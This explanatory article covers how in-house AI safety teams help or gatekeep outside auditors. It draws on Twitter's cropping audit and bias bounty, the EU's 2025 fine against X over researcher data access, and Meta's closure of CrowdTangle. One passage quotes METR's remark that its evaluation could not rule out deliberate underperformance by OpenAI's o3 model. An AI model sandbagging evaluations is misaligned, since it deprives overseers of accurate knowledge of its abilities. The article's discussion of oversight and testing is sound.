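# In-house safety teams at AI companies and their role in external auditing

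## What in-house teams do for auditors from outside

AI companies employ people to find or reduce harm from the companies' own systems. Some test new models before release, while others write and enforce rules against abuse, study bias, or deal with governments. Researchers, testing organisations, journalists and regulators examine the same systems from outside. They usually need something that only the company can give, such as an early copy of a model, a data feed, an explanation of how the system works or a promise not to sue. Few laws yet entitle them to it, so an employee, often someone on a safety team, decides whether to provide it.

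An in-house safety team, broadly defined, is any group of employees who work on safety. A trust and safety team writes and enforces rules against abuse by users of a platform or product. A responsible-AI team studies bias, transparency and social harm in the systems the company builds. Companies with the most capable models also have staff who measure dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these staff first check whether a model has crossed a threshold, for example by giving substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, they check whether the risk remaining after the company's safeguards is low enough to proceed.

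### Who counts as outside

An external auditor is anyone who examines a company's systems or conduct without being its employee. An invited auditor works by agreement with the company and on its terms, as when a testing organisation is contracted to probe a model before launch. An uninvited auditor has no agreement and works from the public product or public data. An inside ally is an employee who helps either kind of auditor get access, understand the system or turn a finding into a fix.

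Research papers use other terms for these people, and use them inconsistently. In 2018, Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give this as an example of a third-party audit but concede that a consultant paid by the company may not count as "external". Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, treat auditors as internal if they have any contract with the target. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired auditor external and keep "third-party" for people the company has not hired. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, use "second party" for research that the developer authorises.

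| | Company's own staff | Invited auditor | Uninvited auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues, 2022 | first party, internal | third party, though perhaps not external | external oversight, by convention not an audit |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal, if under contract | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external, if hired | third-party |
| Harrington and Vermeulen | in-house | second party | third party |

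A claim that external audits change little can therefore mean opposite things in two papers. The column headings avoid this ambiguity because they are based on who employs the auditor and whether the company agreed to the work, both of which a reader can often check.

Neither fact determines whether an auditor is independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says independence requires freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. An invited auditor may have excellent means but little freedom to publish, while a journalist with an ordinary account has the freedom but limited means. Regulators have not set a standard either. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), what independence and qualifications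 it should expect of outside evaluators.

### Five kinds of help

The usual starting point is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a paper by nine authors, eight of them at Google. It pointed out that outsiders could see only a model's outputs, for instance through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Companies withheld training data and intermediate versions of the model as trade secrets, and outside audits tended to come after release, when the system had already affected people. Staff could look at everything while the product was still in development.

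That gap has narrowed for a handful of evaluators. Since March 2026, some have worked in company offices with access close to an employee's. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment and note that most outside testing of the leading models still goes through an API.

An in-house team can start by opening access to outside auditors. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen compared six developers and found that four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection) ran schemes for subsidised API use. Applicants described themselves and their project, then waited about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite Longpre and colleagues, who reported a "strong impression" that contact with OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances, and that developers put few resources into selection.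 This is a plain example of the ally effect, though the evidence is an impression rather than a measurement. Much has changed since those interviews in spring 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators with employee-like privileges. Even so, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, judge that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, including for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models.

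Outside auditors with access to a system still need someone to explain it. At one time, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini added text to users' image requests so that pictures of people came out more diverse. A researcher measuring bias in those pictures measured the model and the added text together, and could not separate their effects unless someone disclosed the added text. Missing information can also weaken an evaluation's conclusions. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR wrote that it had "limited access to information about the model" that mattered for interpreting the results, and that its set-up could not rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend interviews and demonstrations because the staff who run a safety system know where it is weak and often have never written it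 down.

In-house teams also prepare evidence for outside auditors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outsider who wants to confirm a company's own test result needs a near-identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Some staff have to keep that record, and others have to check it for personal data and trade secrets before the company shares it. In 2020, Raji and colleagues saw this as a main benefit of internal audits, since each stage produces documents that third parties can later use. If a company dissolves the team that ran the tests, outsiders lose future records as well as help with the old ones.

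An audit finding has little effect until it reaches someone who can change the product. Raji and colleagues advised internal auditors to identify those decision-makers, because audit results are often ambiguous and easy to set aside. Birhane and colleagues note that outsiders can publish freely but companies can ignore them, and that even insiders struggle to persuade colleagues to act. An ally inside the company can repeat the test in the company's own environment, turn the finding into an engineering task and raise it again if it is rejected. Charnock and colleagues recommend a more formal arrangement, in which each developer makes one senior employee accountable for reviewing findings and serious unresolved concerns go to the board.

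The last way in-house teams help is by protecting outside researchers from account suspensions. Safety testing often means trying to make a model produce what its rules forbid, so automated abuse filters can mistake careful researchers for attackers. Harrington and Vermeulen cite evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Researchers who tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost several paid accounts without a refund.

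Outside auditors risk lawsuits as well as bans. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, allows companies to sue people who exceed their authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but neither step clearly protects someone who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text. In-house staff can exempt an account in advance, restore it on appeal, or get the company's lawyers to promise in writing not to sue. For example, four developers supplied interfaces that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts at a public testing event during the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. At the time of the 2024 review, only OpenAI and Anthropic gave an explicit legal promise, and only for security research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still listed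 such protections as something for developers and lawmakers to put in place.

### One request, step by step

These kinds of help depend on each other. In a hypothetical example, a small testing group asks a developer for early access to a model due out in five weeks, to find out whether it can break into a company's network on its own.

| Step | Who has to act | What stops if the post is empty |
|---|---|---|
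| Request | An external-testing lead on the safety team reads it, judges the group competent and argues for time before launch | The email sits in a general inbox. Nobody refuses, and the launch date passes |
| Terms | A lawyer settles confidentiality and publication; a security engineer vets the testers | There is no contract, so the group gets the public product after launch |
| Access | An engineer issues credentials for the right version and exempts the accounts from automatic bans | The abuse filter suspends the accounts on the second day |
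| Explanation | A researcher who worked on the model shares the tools and settings that bring out its full ability | The tests run and the model scores low. The group cannot tell weakness from a poor set-up |
| Evidence | An evaluation engineer hands over the company's own results, prompts and scoring rules | The group can report its own figure but cannot check the company's |
| Finding | A manager with power over the launch reads that the model got in on three attempts out of ten, and orders a fix and a second test | The report arrives and the launch goes ahead |
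| Publication | A member of the safety team argues with the lawyers about redaction, the removal of non-public information at the company's request | The lawyers decide alone, and probably cut more |

Most of these failures are hard to detect from outside. Only the account ban produces an event that the group can point to, and an unanswered email looks the same as a refusal. Failure at the explanation step is the most worrying, because the work continues and ends in a published result that wrongly reassures people.

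Outside audits also depend on people who don't work on a safety team, such as lawyers and security engineers. They keep their jobs when a company cuts its safety staff, but they lose the colleague who was following up with them about the auditors' request. The cut can therefore slow an audit even though nobody decided to stop it.

Most of the table does not apply to an uninvited group, which needs no contract and expects no briefing. The group still runs into the abuse filter and still needs someone to receive its findings, so losing the in-house team should hurt it only in those two ways.

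### The same staff as gatekeepers

All of this assumes the staff want the outsider to succeed. There is an equally serious case that in-house teams mainly protect the company and that auditors would be better off without them.

The in-house staff who give outside auditors access also choose which auditors get it. Harrington and Vermeulen call developers gatekeepers, free to favour research that suits their priorities or threatens them less. Their examples are mild but fit this claim. Inflection brought in outside testers for biological risk, a field it had already marked as dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that its testers for GPT-4 leaned towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. OpenAI later recruited more widely. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if reviews are left to the developer's discretion, the developer may commission them when it expects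 good results.

In-house staff can also narrow the questions that auditors ask. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that critics had faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, which sells hiring software, for concentrating on measurable fairness problems while giving less attention to privacy, misinformation and the validity of the product. This need not be cynical, since any team with limited time tends to focus on what it can count. Outsiders under contract face similar pressure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites Becerra Sandoval and Jing on how the conditions of an assessment can favour fast, quantitative methods over slower study of how a system works in society. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks or data to an evaluation and setting its framework, which covers what counts as harm, how to score it and how to analyse the results. An invited auditor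 may contribute many tasks and a lot of data without setting any of the framework.

An audit lends a company credibility whatever its scope. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to examine its assessment tools, set the scope itself, and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

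In-house staff who want to help outside auditors may not be able to do much, because they answer to the company. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Outside auditors can lose an inside ally if the company dismisses that person.

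Uninvited auditors have a strong record. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, law firms, civil society groups, consultants and governments. Journalism had the most impact of any field they examined. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements. It also helped end an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Cen and Alur argue that outsiders can manage alone because evidence from querying a system is firmly attributable to that system, and the same test works at every company without exposing trade secrets. They acknowledge that such tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

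How far that record applies to current models depends largely on whether outsiders can reach them. The audits in the 2018–2022 sample mostly dealt with things the public could reach, such as advertising systems, search engines and published datasets. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, or an AI agent that only the company's engineers use, unless the company lets them, so the ally view looks stronger for those systems. For public products, the gatekeeper view deserves at least as much weight. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the type of auditor matters less for impact than the audit's target, scope, goal and communication, which fits neither view especially well.

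The two views predict different results when a company cuts its safety team. If the staff mostly helped auditors, requests should go unanswered, researchers should lose accounts with nobody to appeal to, and reported faults should stay open longer. If the staff mostly screened auditors, uninvited auditors should notice little change, and those who still get in should face fewer limits on what they can ask and publish. Invited audits could fall in either case, so the time a company takes to fix reported faults is better evidence than the number of audits.

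### Why the evidence is thin

Testing those predictions is hard, partly because companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams. Outsiders learn of cuts from the press or from people who lost their jobs, and often don't know how many staff remain or what they now do. Companies rarely publish internal audit work on particular products either, as Birhane and colleagues found. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts with invited auditors that let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of audits, on terms the public seldom sees. Evaluators who never got a reply from a company have no report to publish, so these failed attempts are missing from the record.

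Cuts to in-house safety teams also tend to coincide with other changes, which makes their effect on outside auditors hard to isolate. A new owner may dismiss the team, raise the price of data and change the rules for researchers within a few months, and any one of these could shut outsiders out. Likewise, a company under public pressure may hire safety staff and admit evaluators at the same time without the staff having caused the access. The most informative cases are those in which outsiders made the same request before and after a cut and can name the employee who handled it the first time.

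## Twitter: a team that invited auditors, and what followed its dismissal

Twitter had a responsible-AI team that had paid outsiders to find flaws in its software. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, and within about a week it dismissed nearly all of that team. Academics had been collecting public Twitter posts since 2006, and many of them asked for the same data after the sale.

### The ethics team and its cropping audit

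Twitter shortened the name of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team to META before Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, joined when Twitter bought her start-up, which worked on managing AI risks. Jutta Williams, the product lead, had worked at Google and Facebook. According to Gizmodo (2022), the team's task was to audit Twitter's own algorithms for unintended harm and bias, and it sought out engineers and researchers who had openly criticised large technology companies.

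Its best-known audit began with an outsider's complaint. On Friday 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Over the weekend other users ran their own tests with pictures of people of different races, genders and ages. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, which draws on interviews with the team, the most popular of these posts received hundreds of thousands of likes and shares.

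Twitter was cropping pictures with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first. Developers train such models on eye-tracking recordings, often of students on college campuses. Nobody had designed the model to prefer any kind of face, but it reproduced the viewing habits of the people recorded. Williams described the effect as "multiplying, 100 million times, an unconscious bias". Twitter had used the model for its roughly 200 million daily users since January 2018.

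The ethics team spent four months testing it. They compared how the model cropped people by gender, by race, and by both together. The crops tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. Kyra Yee, a research engineer on the team, later called the study limited, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. Twitter published the results in May 2021, eight months after Madland's post, and began showing photos of standard shape uncropped on phones. The change took longer to reach the website. By late 2021, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the company had announced that it would stop cropping photos in previews.

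Madland and the other users had found the problem within days. The team then tested for it systematically and changed the product. Twitter faced so much public ridicule that it might have dropped the feature even without the team.

### The bias bounty

Yee wanted the public to be able to report problems the team had not thought of. In computer security, companies pay strangers to report flaws in their software, a practice called a "bug bounty", and Chowdhury proposed paying people to find bias in the same way. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, was taking ideas for the DEF CON hacker conference in early August 2021, so the team had about four weeks to plan and run a contest.

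Getting the contest approved took the support of several influential people at the company. Parag Agrawal, then chief technology officer, agreed first. Chowdhury and Williams then met Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, who tweeted his support. Williams handled the budget and dealt with the legal, security and marketing departments. The team needed entry terms that let anyone in any country take part, and a contract with HackerOne, its partner for the contest. Some colleagues worried about trade secrets, but Twitter had already open-sourced the cropping code. Williams found that mentioning Agrawal's approval resolved most other delays.

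From 30 July to 6 August anyone could study the code and submit an assessment of its biases. Eight entries had arrived by the last evening, and by the next morning there were four times as many. The team had less than 48 hours to grade them.

Chowdhury told Tech Brew, for *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, that the scoring rubric was the hardest part. People disagree about what counts as harm, whereas a security flaw either exists or doesn't. The rubric scored entries by the type of harm (such as stereotyping or psychological harm), its severity and the number of users affected. Entrants earned extra points for explaining clearly how a bias would hurt a community. Three of the four judges came from outside Twitter, and the fourth, Peiter Zatko, was its head of security.

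Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Twitter paid $7,000 in all, including $1,000 for second place, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries. Other winners found that the crops rarely included people in wheelchairs, favoured emoji with lighter skin tones and, in memes, were more likely to show English text than Arabic. Platformer also reports a bias against people with white or grey hair. The staff's own four-month study had covered none of these biases, which outsiders found in a week.

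Twitter still set the terms of the contest. It chose the algorithm, which it had partly retired three months earlier, and its staff wrote the rubric. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the design but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. This rule gave researchers less reason to look for bias against small groups, such as trans people, even though such groups can suffer the worst harm. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, though she acknowledged that this would need a lot of investment.

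### The study of political amplification

In October 2021 Twitter published a 27-page study of its own ranking system. The researchers compared how far tweets by elected politicians in seven countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and Japan) spread in the timeline ranked by Twitter's algorithm and in the chronological one. Politicians' tweets generally spread further in the ranked timeline. In every country except Germany, right-wing politicians gained more from the ranking than left-wing ones. Among the news organisations studied, which were mainly American, right-leaning outlets gained more than left-leaning ones.

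Twitter was confident that the effect existed but could not explain it. A ranked feed combines predictions from many models, sometimes dozens, about what a user will like, share or comment on. The way those predictions were weighted might have favoured the right, or right-wing politicians might have written posts that drew more comments, which the system then rewarded. Platformer noted that even a full explanation would not settle what Twitter ought to do, and Chowdhury wanted that question discussed in public.

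Outsiders would have struggled to do this work, because only the company could see what its ranking had shown to whom. The company alone also decided whether to publish the results. Platformer credited Twitter for publishing them, but noted that they were unlikely to prompt a full Congressional investigation and that a company much smaller than Google or Facebook had less to fear from them. It also warned that such teams are fragile, and that executives who welcome their findings one year may cut or reorganise them the next.

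### The layoffs of November 2022

On the evening of Thursday 3 November 2022, days after Musk completed his purchase, Twitter emailed its roughly 7,500 employees to announce layoffs. About 3,500 people lost their jobs. Kristian Lum, a member of the ethics team, wrote that the company had let go "the entire META team minus one", and Chowdhury was among those dismissed. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, listed algorithmic transparency and amplification among the work that was gone.

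Other groups that dealt with harm lost staff too. Gizmodo reported that Twitter had disbanded its human rights team, which investigated abuse of journalists, activists and dissidents. *Musk’s Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*, an article in The Hill by New York University researchers, also lists among the staff lost the director of public policy and elections and researchers on Birdwatch, which let ordinary users fact-check posts.

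An email signed only "Twitter" described the cuts as necessary to put the company "on a healthy path". Musk had earlier considered dismissing as many as 75% of the staff, and he reportedly told employees to find up to $1 billion a year in infrastructure savings. Other technology companies were also laying off staff in those months. Cost can explain the deep cuts, but it explains less well why the ethics team lost almost everyone when the company as a whole lost half its staff. Gizmodo inferred that the new management considered the team's work redundant.

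### The end of free data

The New York University researchers worried most about access to data. They called Twitter one of the most open platforms for academic study and pointed out that no US law required it to stay open. Academics collected posts through Twitter's programming interface, and from 2021 an academic version gave them large volumes.

The academic version outlasted the ethics team by some months. On 30 March 2023 the company, which became X later that year, announced new commercial plans. It said academics could use these plans while it looked for new ways to serve them. The academic version closed that spring with no replacement. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), the legal text behind its later fine, records what researchers could buy.

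| Plan | Price per month | What a researcher could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Free | nothing | nothing, since the plan allowed only uploads |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 posts |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million posts |
| Enterprise | from $42,000 | by negotiation |

Users publish several hundred million posts a day, so 10,000 a month is too few for most studies of how false claims or abuse spread. One researcher who paid for the Basic plan told the European Commission that it supported only "a skeleton of research". By the Commission's conservative count, more than a hundred projects stopped or never started between April and November 2023, including some with European Union grants. Researchers who regained access later could not collect everything they had missed, because disinformation and hate speech often disappear within weeks.

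### The legal duty to share public data

In Europe, researchers' access to X's data soon stopped depending on the company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, puts the heaviest duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. These duties applied to X from 28 August 2023. Article 40(12) requires such platforms to give researchers access to publicly visible data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible.

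Researchers qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, can keep the data secure, and request no more data than the project needs. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections, public security and fundamental rights. They need not belong to a university or live in Europe. Article 40(4) separately covers non-public data and works through national regulators.

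For the first ten weeks, X offered researchers its paid plans and, it later told the Commission, a general email address for queries. X had never told researchers they could use the address for this purpose, and none of those the Commission interviewed knew of it. On 12 October 2023, the Commission sent X a formal request for information that covered the researcher duty. X opened an application form on 9 November.

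The form drew 151 applications in two months, and X approved none before 26 January 2024. X told the Commission that three employees reviewed the applications alongside other duties. Their first instructions had no clear procedure for approving applicants. Drawing on the decision, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 4.7% by May 2024, while *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a rejection rate of 95.8%. The two figures sum to slightly more than 100%, but either implies that X accepted about one applicant in twenty.

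The Commission examined how X had made these refusals. In its internal guidance, X underlined the word "solely" in the rule on how researchers may use the data, and reviewers turned down projects that touched on anything beyond risks in the Union. They refused two applicants purely for working outside Europe, after sending them several rounds of questions. On the application form, X asked about an organisation's board members, shareholders and indirect funders, and two researchers told the Commission they feared that X was mapping who paid for research in their field. X had recently sued several researchers who had criticised it. X used a standard text for most refusals and told recipients that nobody would read their replies.

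Researchers whom X accepted received the equivalent of the Pro plan free, normally for six months. Fabbri notes that its limit of a million posts a month was a tenth of the old academic allowance. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had deliberately written a narrow proposal that X could not refuse. X still asked three times for confirmation that the study would cover only misinformation about elections. X's terms of service prohibited scraping (automated copying of public pages) without its written consent, so unsuccessful applicants had no permitted way to collect the data themselves.

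### The fine of December 2025

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. Of this, €45 million was for selling blue checkmarks to any subscriber while they still looked like proof of identity, €35 million was for X's advertising database, and €40 million was for shutting out researchers in breach of Article 40(12). The penalty for shutting out researchers was a third of the total, slightly more than the 30% that Marsh and Seiling give. The advertising database exists so that outsiders can check who pays for which advertisements, so €75 million of the fine, or 62.5%, concerned outside scrutiny.

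The Commission found that the breaches had lasted at least 27 months, and it treated the novelty of the law as a reason for a lower fine. According to Marsh and Seiling, it upheld all its preliminary complaints about researchers' access except the one about how long access lasted, and its decision drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts. Some of them had audited X without help from inside the company. The Institut des Systèmes Complexes, a French research institute, checked X's database for the advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them. The Commission's own research later supported this result. Fabbri observes that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reached most of the Commission's conclusions.

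X had contested the findings throughout. It argued that the Commission had given platforms no guidance on the duty, that its procedures went further than the law required, that it had good reasons to forbid indiscriminate scraping, and that it did not forbid qualified researchers to scrape. In February 2026 it appealed to the General Court of the European Union. Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal* (2026) quotes its complaint of an "incomplete and superficial investigation". X.AI Holdings, which owned X after Musk's AI company xAI bought it, brought its own action. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), one of its eight pleas is that Article 40(12) does not contain the obligations on the scope and manner of access that the Commission read into it. A ruling in favour of that plea would narrow the duty to researchers on every large platform.

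The case has also become a diplomatic dispute. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on American technology companies and the American people (Chan 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the court challenge, and the Commission answered that it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

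### What X had done by late 2026

The decision gave X 90 working days to propose remedies for the database and for researchers' access, with daily penalties if it failed. The Commission found the first proposals inadequate and accepted a revised plan in July 2026. Under the plan, X will give eligible researchers free public data, screen applications faster, and change its terms to stop forbidding these researchers from scraping. An outside auditor will then assess the changes, and X must carry out the auditor's recommendations.

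The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. In response, the Commission clarified several points for X to take into account. X has six months, until January 2027, to put the plan into effect. As of early December 2026, researchers have X's commitments and the Commission's promise to monitor them.

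Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomed the plan but gave reasons to doubt it. LK Seiling of the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project, tracks researchers' correspondence with platforms, and in July the tracker listed no applicants who had received direct access from X. X also promised to stop excluding eligible researchers "in error", which implies that the earlier refusals were mistakes. Samuel suspects X may have agreed to the plan mainly to avoid the daily penalties. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers, has asked the court to let it join the case.

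### Losing the team, the owner and the prices

Within about five months, Twitter came under a new owner, dismissed its ethics team and began charging for access to its data. All three changes affected outsiders, and their order helps to separate their effects.

The loss of the ethics team cannot by itself have ended researchers' access to Twitter's data, because the academic interface kept running for months afterward. Researchers' main contacts for data were Twitter's developers, not Chowdhury's group, and the developers regularly answered their questions in a public forum. The European Commission notes that these replies stopped at some point between spring 2023 and July 2024. This is the clearest sign that outside researchers lost allies inside Twitter, and those allies were engineers without safety titles.

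Price explains the cancelled projects of 2023 well, but not the refusals that followed. From November 2023, X charged successful applicants nothing and still refused about 19 in 20. Understaffing explains some of the delay, but the instructions to read the law narrowly and the questions about funders were deliberate. With more time, the three reviewers might only have refused applicants faster.

Musk is the most likely common cause of the layoffs, the new prices and the restrictive reading of the law, since all three came while he controlled the company. Other platforms' behavior supports this. The Commission noted that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, which fall under the same law, gave qualified researchers free access. It is doubtful that a surviving ethics team could have changed X's course, because its influence in 2021 had depended on Agrawal and Dorsey, and under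 Musk it would have needed his support.

Losing the team probably mattered more for the work it had run itself. Nobody remained to repeat the bounty or continue the amplification study, and users with a complaint like Madland's no longer had the group that had turned his into a product change. X was also slower to fix a later problem. Twitter changed its cropping eight months after the first complaint. In December 2023 the Commission formally raised X's failure to provide a working interface to its advertising database. X claimed to have fixed a bug in July 2024, but the interface still malfunctioned when the Commission tried it in February 2025, nearly fourteen months after raising the problem. The two cases differ too much for a firm conclusion, since Twitter could simply switch off an embarrassing cropping feature, while the interface involved a legal duty that X disputed.

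The record also complicates the prediction that losing in-house staff would barely affect uninvited auditors. Most academics who studied Twitter worked on their own questions, without any agreement about what they would find, and they lost more than anyone. They had always depended on the company, because it could charge for the only practical way to collect public posts in bulk.

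## Meta: the CrowdTangle team and the loss of contacts

Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram also needed the company for data, but they got it through CrowdTangle, a finished product with its own staff that let them search and monitor public posts. Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016, broke up its team in April 2021 and, after renaming itself Meta, closed the tool on 14 August 2024. For more than three years, outsiders could still use the tool without most of the people behind it, so the effect of losing the team can be seen separately from the effect of losing the data.

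Meta also takes reports of dangerous posts from hundreds of civil-society groups. These groups need someone at Meta to read their reports and act on them, and Meta has been cutting the staff who might do that work.

### The tool and the staff who taught it

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011. Silverman has said it began as a tool for community organisers, but publishers soon used it to follow how stories spread, and CNN, BuzzFeed and NBC signed up. Facebook made it free. Users could build a list of accounts, watch how their posts performed over time, follow a link back to each post and export the results. CrowdTangle counted engagement (likes, shares and comments) but not reach (the number of people who saw a post), a difference Facebook's executives later emphasised.

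Outside groups used CrowdTangle for their own monitoring. On 17 May 2022, when several US states held primary elections, Jesse Littlewood of the voter group Common Cause searched for false stories about "ballot mules", people supposedly dropping off ballots in bulk. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Pulls Support for Tool Used to Keep Misinformation in Check*, he easily found dozens of posts sharing a "Wanted" poster that falsely accused a woman in Georgia, and he alerted Facebook and Twitter. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino worked on a project that used CrowdTangle data to spot accounts sharing links in coordination, and passed the results to fact-checkers three times a day.

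Facebook's staff encouraged outside use of CrowdTangle by training academics and newsrooms, and in 2020 the company gave election boards in every US state access. "We were trained on CrowdTangle by people who worked at Facebook," Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, says in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. The CrowdTangle staff worked on a data product and were not a safety team, but researchers saw them as allies inside the company.

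### A team broken up, a tool left running

In April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call that Facebook was breaking up the team. Roose (2021), in *Inside Facebook's Data Wars*, reports that CrowdTangle had run almost independently since Facebook bought it. Facebook moved it under the integrity team, which worked against misinformation and hate speech, reassigned some of its staff to other divisions, and took day-to-day management away from Silverman. The reorganisation ended the team as a unit, but its members kept jobs. Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* quotes Facebook's spokesperson as saying the point was to "better integrate CrowdTangle into the product team focused on transparency".

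Outsiders saw the effects within a year. Reuters' *Meta pauses new users from joining analytics tool CrowdTangle* (2022) reports that the company stopped admitting new users in January 2022, citing "staffing constraints". This is unusually direct evidence, because companies seldom tell outsiders that they lost access for lack of staff. Rappler's *Meta to reportedly shut down CrowdTangle*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that five engineers in London were by then keeping the tool running. According to *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, in August 2022 users told AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, that nobody had updated the tool for 16 months and that it sometimes broke down altogether. That dates the last update to about April 2021, the month of the reorganisation.

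People who already had accounts could still work, as Littlewood did in May 2022, but new users could not start. Outside access got worse after the reorganisation put CrowdTangle inside what would ordinarily be called a safety team, so safety staff do not always help outsiders. The help researchers had received came from a group whose main job was to serve them.

Silverman left the company. Poynter (2022) reported that by August 2022 he was working with congressional offices on a bill that would require large platforms to provide a version of CrowdTangle.

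### The Meta Content Library

In March 2024 Meta set a closing date for CrowdTangle and pointed researchers to the Meta Content Library, which a selected group had been testing since 2023. More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, signed a letter asking Meta to keep CrowdTangle until January 2025, after the US presidential election, but Meta refused.

Proof News, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute compared the two tools in a joint investigation, published in CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). They found that the new tool had fewer features on eleven key topics, but also had some that CrowdTangle lacked. The table shows the main differences as of mid-2024, with user numbers from Engadget.

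| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | anyone, until Meta paused sign-ups in 2022 | academic and non-profit researchers who pass vetting |
| Number of users | tens of thousands | reportedly several hundred |
| Views of a post | no | yes |
| Comments on public posts | no | yes |
| A post's performance over time | yes | no |
| Performance of a saved list of accounts | yes | no |
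| Direct links to posts | yes | no |
| Export of results | yes, including automatic export | restricted |

Meta's spokesperson, Erin McPike, conceded the limit on downloads but said the library had "more comprehensive data" from a wider range of accounts and profiles. Both points can be true, since the library may hold more data while giving fewer people access and letting them download less. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, disputes that the library holds more. She told Engadget that researchers had reported getting fewer than 50 results in the library for searches that used to return hundreds on CrowdTangle, though she called these reports anecdotal.

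The exclusions mainly affected journalists. Reporters could apply only if they worked for a non-profit newsroom or partnered with a research institution. Academics who wanted to query the library with their own software had to apply through an archive at the University of Michigan and provide ethics board approval, institutional signatures and evidence of technical skill. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin said that some applications were pending for a month or longer during the US election campaign.

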